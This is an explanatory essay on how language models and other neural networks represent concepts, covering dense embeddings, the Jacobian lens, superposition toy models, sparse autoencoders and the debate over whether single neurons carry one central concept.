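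Sharing can also carry over false information from one word to another, a mistake that a local code never makes. With the embeddings in the table, a step on "cat purred" raises the score for "purred" after "dog" by 0.4. A later step on "dog" followed by a different word can subtract 0.1·(2, 0) from the weights for "purred", leaving (0, 0.1). "Cat" then correctly scores 0.1 and "dog" 0, but "Tuesday" scores 0.2. No pair of weights can give "cat" a positive score and the other two exactly 0, so removing the error completely takes a third dimension.

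Generalization through similarity is a good reason to reject one unit per word, but not to reject one unit per property. The benefit comes from overlap between vectors, and vectors can overlap without being dense. If a network has one unit each for "animal", "pet", "purrs" and "barks", then "cat" is (1, 1, 1, 0) and "dog" is (1, 1, 0, 1). Their dot product is 2, so learning still carries over from one word to the other. Rotating a set of embeddings also leaves every dot product unchanged, so the amount carried over in a step like the one above does not depend on whether each property has its own coordinate.

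### What the first results showed

Bengio and colleagues compared their network with n-gram models by perplexity. This is the geometric average of 1 divided by the probability the model gave to each actual next word. A model that chose evenly among 250 words would have a perplexity of 250, so lower is better. On the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of English, the best network scored 252 and the best n-gram model 312. On a larger set of Associated Press news, with 14 million words for training, the network scored 109 and the n-gram model 117.

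The figures of 252 and 109 come from averaging the network's predictions with those of a three-word n-gram model. On the Brown corpus, the network alone scored 276, still clearly better than 312.

The n-gram model that scored 312 sorts the vocabulary into 500 classes, which makes it a version of the "one unit per group of words" idea. The best n-gram model without classes scored 321, so grouping helped a little, but models with 150 or 2,000 classes did worse than the one without any. Dense vectors don't require choosing a number of groups, because two words can be alike to any degree.

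The network probably succeeded for reasons besides better similarity. A version with dense vectors but no hidden units scored 310 by itself, about the same as the class-based model, and adding 50 hidden units brought the score down to 268. The network also improved when it could use four previous words rather than two, whereas the n-gram models barely changed. The experiments did not include a network with a separate hidden unit for each word, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from sharing between words. Bengio and colleagues also tried fixed vectors computed from how often words occur near each other, and these did not work, which suggests that it matters how a model gets its vectors.

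### How context changes a word's vector

In the 2003 model, "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. In a transformer, a token's embedding is only the starting value. Suppose the embedding of "bank" is (2, 0). In "the river bank", attention uses information from "river" to add (0, 2) to this vector. In "the savings bank", it adds (0, −2). The results are (2, 2) and (2, −2), which have a dot product of 0.

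Both still have 2 as their first number, so later layers can recognize the word as "bank". The sense in "a bank of switches" would be a third point in the same space and would not need its own unit. This is much easier than deciding in advance how many units "bank" should have.

Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, give the same explanation for "game", whose vector depends on whether the preceding text is about sports or poaching. Text that comes after a word can't affect that word's vector. In "the bank of the river", the model computes the vector at "bank" before it processes "river", so later positions have to hold the information about which sense of "bank" is meant.

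*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) describes an experiment on how a vector responds to artificial ambiguity. The researchers filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of two countries' embeddings, then gradually shifted the blend from one country to the other. In the early layers, the vector at that position shifted roughly in proportion. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at some threshold. A dense vector can evidently settle on one of two readings, although the measurement does not show whether single neurons do the switching.

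### Reading words from a dense vector

The dot product of a dense vector with the output vector for "water", a column of the unembedding matrix, measures how strongly the dense vector points toward that word, even though it has no unit labeled "water". If the output vector is (1, 1) for "water" and (1, −1) for "loan", the river-bank vector (2, 2) has a dot product of 4 with "water" and 0 with "loan". The savings-bank vector (2, −2) has a dot product of 0 with "water" and 4 with "loan".

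After the last layer, these scores are the logits. Applying the same output vectors to the stream at an earlier layer is called the logit lens. It assumes that a direction represents the same thing at every layer, which is a reasonable approximation near the end of a model but a worse one in earlier layers.

Gurnee and co-authors correct for this with what they call the Jacobian lens. At each layer, they measure how a small change to the stream would change the final stream, both at the same position and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix J for the layer. With h for the stream vector, u for a token's output vector, and a normalization step left out,

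score of the token = u · (J h)

If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. But suppose the later layers turn vectors counterclockwise by 90 degrees on average. An early vector of (2, −2) will become (2, 2), so the logit lens gives "loan" where the Jacobian lens gives "water".

Besides reducing noise, averaging over many contexts picks out vectors that generally make the model more likely to use a word at some point. The researchers call these vectors "verbalizable". In a single context, a vector might raise the word's probability for some reason peculiar to that sentence.

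### Directions for words the model could say

The score u · (J h) equals (Jᵀu) · h, so each token has a fixed direction, Jᵀu, at each layer. Verbalizable representations are therefore directions in the residual stream, and they can be identified without picking out any neurons.

The researchers mainly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the stream's component along the "spider" direction with an equal one along the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar hidden intermediate step, this replacement produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. This is much better evidence than a readout alone, because it shows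 that the model was using the direction.

In this respect, the model has something like one representation per word, but each is a direction rather than a neuron. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular, and adding to one generally adds a little to others. Only about 25 directions are meaningfully active at once.

These directions also account for at most 10% of the stream's variation at any layer, after subtracting what random directions would explain. Yet they have a large effect on the model's output. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They had split each concept's vector into a part made up of token directions, with 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped the first part for another concept's, that concept was among the model's five most likely answers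 in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, rescaled to the same size.

The model's weights also seem to be especially responsive to token directions. The researchers measured how strongly each MLP block responds to different directions. Through the middle layers, the response to token directions rose to about ten times the response to random ones. The response to the directions in which single neurons of the previous layer write was no stronger than to random ones. These are medians over 2,000 directions of each kind, so a few neurons could still be exceptions. But the typical neuron's output is not a common format for words that many parts of the model can use.

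### The comparison with the brain

Nastase and colleagues argue that language models and the brain both use a distributed neural population code, in which meaning depends on the distances and angles between patterns of activity. In their view, no single unit represents a cleanly interpretable concept.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments that use a language model's vectors to predict brain activity. Researchers fit a linear map from the vectors to recordings made inside the skull while people listen or talk, then test it on new material. The map can predict activity for words left out of the fitting. In a study of about 100 hours of conversation, vectors from a speech recognition model predicted brain activity far better than traditional features such as phonemes and parts of speech.

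The test on left-out words does count against one-hot vectors. A map fitted to one-hot vectors has a separate weight for each word, so fitting it to some words gives it no information about the others, just as a step on "cat" did not change anything for "dog". Dense vectors succeed because a left-out word's vector is close to the vectors of words the map was fitted to.

But a good fit doesn't show whether single units in the language model stand for concepts. If we rotate all of the model's vectors, the linear map can undo the rotation and make the same predictions. It would work equally well whether every property had its own coordinate or none did. Similarly, brain recordings that pick up many neurons at once can't show whether single neurons stand for concepts.

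Recordings from individual neurons are more relevant. Nastase and colleagues cite some from language areas in which neurons responded to several linguistic features and were sensitive to context. Page's reply to the face recordings applies here too, since a unit can respond to many things and still represent the one it responds to most. Nastase and colleagues also concede that highly selective "concept cells" seem to conflict with a distributed code, and suggest that making language models sparser might help resolve the conflict.

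Nastase and colleagues caution that good predictions do not, by themselves, show that the brain has a similar architecture or algorithm, and that language models differ from brains in their circuits, learning rules, objectives and training data. They defend the narrower claim that both have developed a distributed, high-dimensional code. That seems plausible for the residual stream, but it describes the overall format and does not establish what any particular neuron in an MLP block does.

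### What a dense vector hides

The most serious objection to dense embeddings is that you can't tell which properties a vector encodes by looking at it. If each property had its own unit, the active units would show which properties were present. To interpret a dense vector, you have to choose which directions to check, and the properties you find depend on that choice.

Suppose "wet" has the direction (1, 0), "cold" has (0, 1) and "snow" has (1, 1). The vector (2, 2) could then mean either wet and cold, each with a strength of 2, or snow with a strength of 2. Choosing the shorter description gives "snow", but that relies on an assumption about how the model works. The Jacobian lens has the same problem on a larger scale. Gurnee and co-authors acknowledge that there is no unique way to break a vector into token directions, so they look for a combination of a few directions, usually no more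 than 25.

The lens is also limited to concepts named by a single token. In the basic method, a concept whose name takes several tokens has no direction of its own, and a concept without a name would be even harder to find. Most of the variation in the stream lies outside the token directions, so an accurate list of words may still leave out most of what is in the stream.

Finding a property in a vector does not show that the model uses it. Gurnee and co-authors gave the model passages in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer when they asked it to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage. Nastase and colleagues argue similarly that we can decode grammatical categories from a model's vectors even if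 those categories don't drive its computations.

Nastase and colleagues nevertheless reject the description of language models as black boxes, because researchers can examine everything inside them. Researchers can record every number, but they may still not know what the numbers represent. This difficulty gives little reason to doubt that models use dense vectors, since a code can work well for a network and be hard for people to read. It does make claims about what a particular vector represents less certain, especially if the model represents more properties than the vector has dimensions.

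## The case for many concepts sharing the same neurons

A layer with 1,000 neurons can represent at most 1,000 features if each feature has its own neuron, or its own direction at right angles to all the others. Language models probably need to represent many more features than that, most of them rare. A model may store facts about a researcher whose name makes up less than one in a million tokens, and a neuron reserved for that researcher would almost never be active. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in such features by giving them slightly overlapping directions.

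In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out the hypothesis that many concepts share the same neurons, and showed that this happens in small networks trained on artificial data. They suspect that it happens in language models too, and that each model is in effect a noisy simulation of a much larger network in which every concept has its own neuron. If so, many neurons in the real model would respond to a mixture of concepts.

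### Five features in two dimensions

Their toy model compresses a list of feature values, x, into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover x:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction in the smaller space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with each direction, and adding the constants in b shifts the results up or down. Each feature in the artificial data is 0 some or most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with a larger penalty for errors on more important features. Because the researchers made the data themselves, they knew exactly what the features were, which nobody knows for a language model.

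In one experiment, x had five features of differing importance and h had only two numbers. What the model learned depended on how often the features were active. The middle column of the table contains values calculated for five independent features.

| How often each feature is active | Chance that two or more are active at once | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | Two features at right angles, three left out |
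| 20% of the time | 26% | Four features in two opposite pairs, one left out |
| 10% of the time | 8% | All five features, arranged as a pentagon |

The model used one dimension per feature when the features were always active, and overlapping directions when they were rarely active. Without the ReLU, the same network never represented more features than it had dimensions, however rarely the features were active.

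### Reading the pentagon

Five features can share two numbers, with their directions spaced 72 degrees apart on a circle: A at (1, 0), B at (0.31, 0.95), C at (−0.81, 0.59), D at (−0.81, −0.59) and E at (0.31, −0.95). The dot product of two neighboring directions is 0.31, and that of two non-neighbors is −0.81. If an active feature has a strength of 1, the readings before ReLU are as follows.

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
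|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only A is active, it reads 1 and leaks 0.31 to each of its neighbors, and ReLU removes the two negative readings. The network can also remove the leaks by making every direction about 20% longer and setting each constant to −0.45. A then reads 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbors read 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks with pentagon arrangements do something similar, with slightly negative constants and longer directions to compensate. With this correction, though, a feature active at half strength would read about 0.28 instead of 0.5.

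Neighboring features can be active together without much harm. When A and B are active, both read 1.31, which is too high, but the other three features correctly read 0 after ReLU. When A and C are active, the readings are badly wrong, because A and C each read only 0.19 while B, which is inactive, reads 0.62.

A and C add up to (0.19, 0.59), the same vector that B would produce at a strength of 0.62, so no method could tell from the vector alone whether A and C are active or only B. This is the superposition catastrophe again, the same loss of information that made RACHEL and MONICA indistinguishable from JOEY and PHOEBE.

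The pentagon therefore works only if such collisions are rare. If p is the chance that each of the five features is active, and they are independent, the chance that at least two are active is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

If five features are independent, the chance that two or more are active at once is 0.1% when each is active 1% of the time, and 81% when each is active half the time. Features in real text aren't independent, but a network can take advantage of that. In the toy models, features that tended to occur together were placed at right angles when there was room, while features that rarely occurred together interfered with each other. A neuron shared by two unrelated topics is therefore roughly what the hypothesis predicts, because unrelated topics seldom come up in the same sentence.

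### Why rare features are worth squeezing in

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network can give the whole dimension to one feature and always output p for the other. Its average squared error is then p(1 − p).

Alternatively, it can represent one feature as +1 and the other as −1. When only one is active, ReLU reads it correctly and sets the other to 0. When both are active they cancel out, so both read 0, for a squared error of 2. This happens with probability p², which makes the average error 2p². Sharing is better whenever

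2p² < p(1 − p), or p < 1/3

The error from sharing is about 50 times smaller at p = 0.01 but twice as large at p = 0.5. When Elhage and colleagues varied both sparsity and importance in a two-feature model, they also found sharp boundaries between leaving a feature out, having it share a dimension and giving it its own.

ReLU makes sharing worthwhile. Without it, an active feature at +1 would make the other feature read −1, an error as large as failing to represent a feature. In a purely linear network, the harm from this interference always outweighs the benefit of representing an extra feature.

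We can compare the three arrangements of five features in the same way, by adding up the squared errors when each feature is active alone at full strength, all five are equally important, and all constants are 0. Giving two features their own dimensions leaves out the other three, for an error of 3. Two opposite pairs leave out one feature, for an error of 1. The pentagon leaves out none but has ten leaks of 0.31, whose squares add up to about 0.96. That's only slightly better than two opposite pairs, but negative constants can remove the leaks, so the pentagon is the best choice once collisions are rare enough.

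### How many directions fit

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles. But if the directions may overlap a little, the number that fit grows exponentially with d. Suppose we choose N directions at random and allow any two of them to have a cosine (the dot product of two vectors of length 1) of at most ε in size. The chance that a given pair breaks this limit is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2), and there are about N²/2 pairs. A set in which no pair breaks it must therefore exist as long as N is less than

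exp(dε²/4)

With an overlap limit of 0.1, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192, so doubling the width squares the number. In 512 dimensions it guarantees only three, which is useless because 512 exactly perpendicular directions are already available. The exponential growth therefore helps only in wide layers or when the network can tolerate larger overlaps.

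A network also can't use all these directions at once, because interference from many active features adds up. If the directions are random, k active features in d dimensions add noise of about √(k/d) to the reading of any other feature. In 4,096 dimensions, 25 active features produce noise of about 0.08, which is easy to filter out. With 1,000 active features, the noise is about 0.49, and the network would often respond as if another feature were active. The number of features a layer can usefully represent therefore depends on both its width and how many features are active at once.

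### Storing features is easier than computing with them

Features that a layer only stores can share a crowded space without causing problems until something reads them, but reading them can be difficult. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that recovering a long sparse list exactly from a shorter vector is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. A neuron can't search for the solution, because it computes only one dot product before applying its nonlinear function.

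Computing with features that share a neuron is even harder because the nonlinear function acts on their sum rather than on each feature separately. If one feature contributes 1 to a neuron and another contributes −1, the neuron computes ReLU(0) = 0, whereas two separate neurons would compute 1 and 0.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network could compute with features that share neurons by training one to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious solution needs two neurons per feature, or 200 in total, but they gave the network only 40. Each neuron represented a single feature when features were often active. Once features were active rarely enough, neurons began to represent more than one feature each, and the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

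The network learned an awkward way to compute two features on one neuron. The neuron's input weights for the two features are 2 and −½, and its output weights are ½ and 2. If the second feature is −1, the neuron's activation is ½, so it contributes the correct 1 to the second output and only ¼ to the first. But if the first feature is 1, the activation is 2, so the neuron contributes the correct 1 to the first output and an incorrect 4 to the second. Another neuron then has to push the second output below zero so that ReLU sets it to zero. Storing the two features without computing on them would not have required this extra neuron.

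A more general limit is also how much information the weights can hold. Nearly perpendicular directions exist in a space whether or not a network uses them, but the weights have to specify each computation, and a rule such as "active if both A and B are active" uses some of that capacity. If the number of neurons in an MLP block grows in proportion to its width, the number of weights grows only with the square of the width. The number of independent rules the block can compute therefore can't keep growing exponentially, as the number of available directions does.

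Many neurons in the absolute-value network had one feature with a large weight and several with small weights. Their strongest activations seemed to reflect a single feature, while their weaker ones seemed to reflect a mix. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models. The resemblance gives the hypothesis some support, though a neuron with one central concept and some noise would produce much the same pattern.

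### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Elhage and colleagues think the best reason to take their toy models seriously is that the models match what researchers see in real neurons, including polysemantic ones. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they could arise in at least three other ways.

Features can be at right angles to each other without lining up with neurons. Sometimes the computation itself calls for this. A network with no neuron that multiplies can still compute the product of x and y from the identity

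xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. A few ReLU neurons can approximate each square, but the neurons that help compute (x + y)² respond when either x or y is large. If x and y measured unrelated things, such a neuron would look polysemantic, even though there are enough neurons to represent the two quantities separately. One could reasonably object that the real features here are x + y and x − y, in which case each neuron would respond to a single feature and the researcher would have looked for the wrong ones.

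A network might also represent features without giving each one its own direction. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for French, 2 for German and 3 for Spanish. It responds to all three languages, but none has its own direction, so this isn't superposition as the hypothesis defines it. Later layers would need several steps to detect German, because the activation must be neither too low nor too high. Elhage and colleagues expect such codes to be inefficient for that reason. The success of methods that read and change directions also suggests that such codes aren't the main way models store information, though a few could easily exist.

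Finally, some computations may not use features at all. A network that has to memorize 1,024 arbitrary facts could give each one a ten-digit binary number and use one neuron per digit. Each neuron would be active for half of the facts, and those facts would have nothing in common. Training is unlikely to produce this exact scheme, but it could produce something like it when a model has to memorize a lot of material with no pattern.

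Superposition seems a more natural explanation than these alternatives for a neuron that responds strongly to several plainly unrelated topics. But one experiment showed that removing superposition isn't enough to make each neuron respond to only one feature. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, so no features could overlap, and individual neurons were still polysemantic.

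Their explanation uses a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, of which exactly one is present at a time. Each feature determines the next token. Training minimizes the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model is certain of the next token after A, but after B, C or D it can only give each of the three possible tokens a probability of ⅓. The average loss is ¾·ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always chooses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, the one that responds to two features.

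### Looking for the features directly

The best-known early attempt to find more features than neurons in a real language model is the one by Bricken and colleagues, who studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the neurons' activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. For an activation vector x, the strength of feature i is

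fᵢ = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)ᵢ

and the autoencoder rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are lists of constants, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to 0. The researchers chose this method over more powerful ones partly because it resembles an MLP layer. A more powerful method might recover features that the model cannot access.

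The researchers trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and mainly analyzed one with 4,096. One of them rated a sample of neurons and features without knowing which were which. His ratings reflected how confidently he could describe what each one responded to and how well the description fit its effects. He considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't even offer a guess about the typical neuron. The sample included only 162 neurons and features in total, but automated ratings also favored the features. When Claude judged from a written description which tokens a feature or neuron would make more likely, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

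A feature for Arabic script is one of the clearest examples of a concept without its own neuron. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. It makes sense for languages to share a neuron because a passage is rarely in two of them at once.

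More surprisingly, one of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the single word "the", each in a different kind of text. After "the" in general mathematical writing, likely next words include "denominator", while in text about machine learning they include "dataset" and "classifier", and separate features helped the model predict each group. These features seem to be less useful for identifying the current word as "the" than for predicting what kind of noun will follow.

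Small autoencoders had many features that were active on every occurrence of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These features look like the word units that localists describe. In larger autoencoders, however, they split into many features for the same token in different contexts, so the number of units a token appears to have depends on how many the researcher makes available. Bricken and colleagues believe that the smaller autoencoders had merged these context-specific features.

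The same problem affects the count of features. With 512 features, the autoencoder had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 it had three, and with 16,384 it had many more. If the count depends on the size of the autoencoder, finding thousands of features in a layer of 512 neurons is weaker evidence of superposition than it appears, because some of them may be finer divisions of the same thing.

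Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description, but they have some evidence that the features are more than an accident of the method. They trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and found the closest match to each feature of the first. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Replacing the MLP activations with the autoencoder's approximation also preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions. The missing 21% could include features that are harder to find or parts of the computation that don't consist of features.

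### Autoencoders on random networks

If sparse autoencoders reveal what a model has learned, they should find much less in a model that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an autoencoder on its activations. It found many features for single tokens, but the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a larger scale in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* and got a more troubling result. They used language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained autoencoders on the residual stream of the ordinary version and of several randomized versions. In some versions they replaced every weight, including the embeddings, with random numbers of similar size.

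A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and had to judge from the description whether the marks were in the right places. The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that "dog" had a different embedding each time it appeared. A good average score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

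One likely reason is that a random network already has something like superposition built into its input. There are more tokens than dimensions, and random embeddings give each token a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. An autoencoder can find these directions, and a label such as "the token *dog*" can describe one accurately, even though the network does nothing useful with it. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparse structure already in the text or may add some of their own, and they leave open which is right.

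The features of trained and random models did differ in how closely they were tied to single tokens. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models it spread more widely in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things, whereas most features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens in all layers. Single-token features are therefore weak evidence for one unit per word, since they appear without any training.

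The result casts less doubt on the best examples from 2023. There is no reason to expect a random model to use an Arabic feature to predict Arabic text, and researchers didn't use the effects of removing that feature to find it. Still, the result means that researchers can't establish superposition in a large model by counting how many features have sensible descriptions.

### Are features the parts of word meanings?

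Even if the features are real, it doesn't follow that word meanings consist of them. On that view, the vector for "king" might be a certain amount of *royal*, *masculine* and *leader*. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) argues against this view and for holism, the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Embeddings seem to fit holism well. "King" is close to "queen" and "prince", and two models with different numbers of dimensions can represent a word the same way if it has the same neighbors in both.

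Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that rebuilding a vector by adding up an autoencoder's features doesn't show that those features are parts of the meaning. Suppose you print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, so you could rebuild the words from a shared stock of strips, but the strips wouldn't be parts of what the words mean.

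The features also seem too specific to be basic meanings. Grindrod looks up the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick* using the 2023 autoencoder, and only four of the 4,096 features contribute noticeably. One is for forms of "grow", one for the ending "-ing", one apparently for first-person text about the passage of time, and one for verbs involving the body. Together they capture how the word is used in that sentence, but the first represents nearly all of its meaning and is hardly simpler than the word itself. A random sample of features from Google's Gemma 2 model includes ones for salt, roofing materials, sports injuries and pilot credentials.

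Part of the problem is that autoencoders activate as few features as they can. Suppose a small autoencoder has features for *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green*, so that a blue square activates two of them. A larger autoencoder can give each of the six colored shapes its own feature and activate just one. This is sparser, but the features are less basic. An autoencoder can also replace a feature for women's names with one for women's names other than "Lily", if "Lily" already has its own feature. Newer designs counteract both tendencies by forcing some features to be more general, though Grindrod finds that their features still don't look much like the building blocks of word meanings.

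Grindrod concludes that features belong on the same level as words, as further points in one network of similarities. This requires features to be countable, which is not obvious, because there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning*. That is plausible for such an unrelated pair, but less so for features that are close together, such as the many versions of "the".

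Holism in this form is compatible with superposition. The hypothesis requires more features than dimensions, whether those features are basic meanings, whole words or colored shapes. Grindrod's argument is also mostly about what sparse autoencoders find. These have a known bias toward specific features, so a model could have more general ones that they miss. The argument does count against the hope that a dictionary of features would reveal a short list of concepts from which a model composes all its words. The largest dictionary Grindrod mentions has 34 million entries, far more than there are tokens in any model's vocabulary.

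## The case for one central concept per neuron

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, helped introduce the superposition hypothesis and now thinks it was mostly a mistake. In his 15 October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main job, and that the other things they respond to are usually related to it. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly instead of first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

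Cammarata sees generalization, which groups similar things, as the opposite of superposition, which groups unrelated things. He thinks networks only generalize, or come close enough that the exceptions don't matter for research. He calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. The technical paper he promised in it appeared on 10 November.

Both explanations can fit the same neuron, such as the one Bricken and colleagues found that responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Superposition explains the mixture by the languages rarely occurring together, while on Cammarata's account the neuron has one coarse concept, text that isn't English. The accounts disagree only about neurons whose inputs have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together, and Cammarata thinks there are very few of those.

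### Recursive generalization

Cammarata calls the way neurons acquire extra inputs recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, because "diy" contains "iy" and stands for "do it yourself". But "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily conclude that it detected two unrelated things.

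Ordinary training can produce this pattern. Suppose each input has two numbers, one for containing "iy" and one for meaning do-it-yourself. Then "iy" is (1, 0), "diy" is (1, 1) and "do it yourself" is (0, 1). A neuron with input weights of (1, 0) gives responses of 1, 1 and 0. If a stronger response to "diy" would help the model, training might add 0.5·(1, 1) to the weights, making them (1.5, 0.5). The responses are now 1.5, 2 and 0.5, so the neuron has begun to respond to "do it yourself" without any training on that phrase. Later training can strengthen or remove the new response, depending on whether it's useful.

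A long enough chain of resemblances could connect almost any two things, so a neuron's final list of inputs is poor evidence of how they came to share it. The order in which they appeared is much better evidence. If recursive generalization is correct, each new input should resemble one the neuron already had, whereas if superposition is correct, an unrelated input could appear without any intermediate step.

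Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow during training and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also retrained InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network, and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret. They were spreading to reasonable, adjacent concepts. This is the right kind of evidence, but it depends heavily on his judgment of which concepts count as adjacent.

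### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is also in InceptionV1. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual account, that it activates for a cat's face, a cat's legs or the front of a car. Cammarata had looked at its images hundreds of times before he asked what single thing they might show. Within seconds, he decided that it was a V shape.

According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron fires for foxes' faces but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred similar neurons, each detecting a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

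The pool table and the train support the V-shape explanation, since a neuron that detected only cats and cars should not respond to either. But HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is a weaker claim than saying that the neuron detects V shapes. Suppose the neuron's activation were 10 for a pointed cat face, 10 for the front of a car and 3 for a plain V. The V shape would explain why cats and cars share a neuron, but it would not explain most of the neuron's activity. It is also unclear how a V shape accounts for the legs.

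Cammarata also rejects the circuit that he and Chris Olah used to introduce superposition. It seemed to show a car feature spreading into unrelated dog neurons, which they took to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This removes an influential example, but the 2022 toy models don't depend on it.

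### Giving a network more or less room

Cammarata's best evidence from image recognition comes from changing the network. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He attributes this to an architecture that made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools that made the neurons seem less interpretable than they were. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easily interpretable with more recent architectural improvements and the same model size and training data.

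He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, individual neurons in the smallest versions should have combined unrelated things. He reports that they instead represented broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars.

This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons does not always lead to arbitrary mixtures, but it's weaker evidence about language models. In the toy models, features shared dimensions only when they were rarely active. An image classifier may need mostly common features such as edges and poses, whereas a language model also stores facts about people who are almost never mentioned.

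### Concepts that aren't words

One of Cammarata's examples from a language model is a neuron for the righteous satisfaction of finding that a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, quotes him as saying that neurons for feelings or social cues like this are among the most common his team has found. English has no single word for the feeling, and a sentence can express it without using "bargain" or "righteous", as in "My $12 kettle has outlived two of my brother's fancy ones."

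Another neuron, in a frontier model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses containing Base64 text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both contained "pr" words.

Base64 converts three characters at a time into four, so the same letters look different depending on where they fall. For example, "pro" becomes "cHJv" and "apr" becomes "YXBy". Both originals contain "pr", but their encodings have no characters in common. A researcher who looked only at the encoded text would see no reason for one neuron to respond to both.

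Neither neuron is a word unit. The bargain neuron is for something more specific than any one word, and the "pr" neuron is for a fragment that occurs in thousands of words. Even Cammarata's Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and some of its apparently unrelated activity occurs where "boat" is about to come next. If the literal claim were true, a neuron for "Titanic" would respond only to that word.

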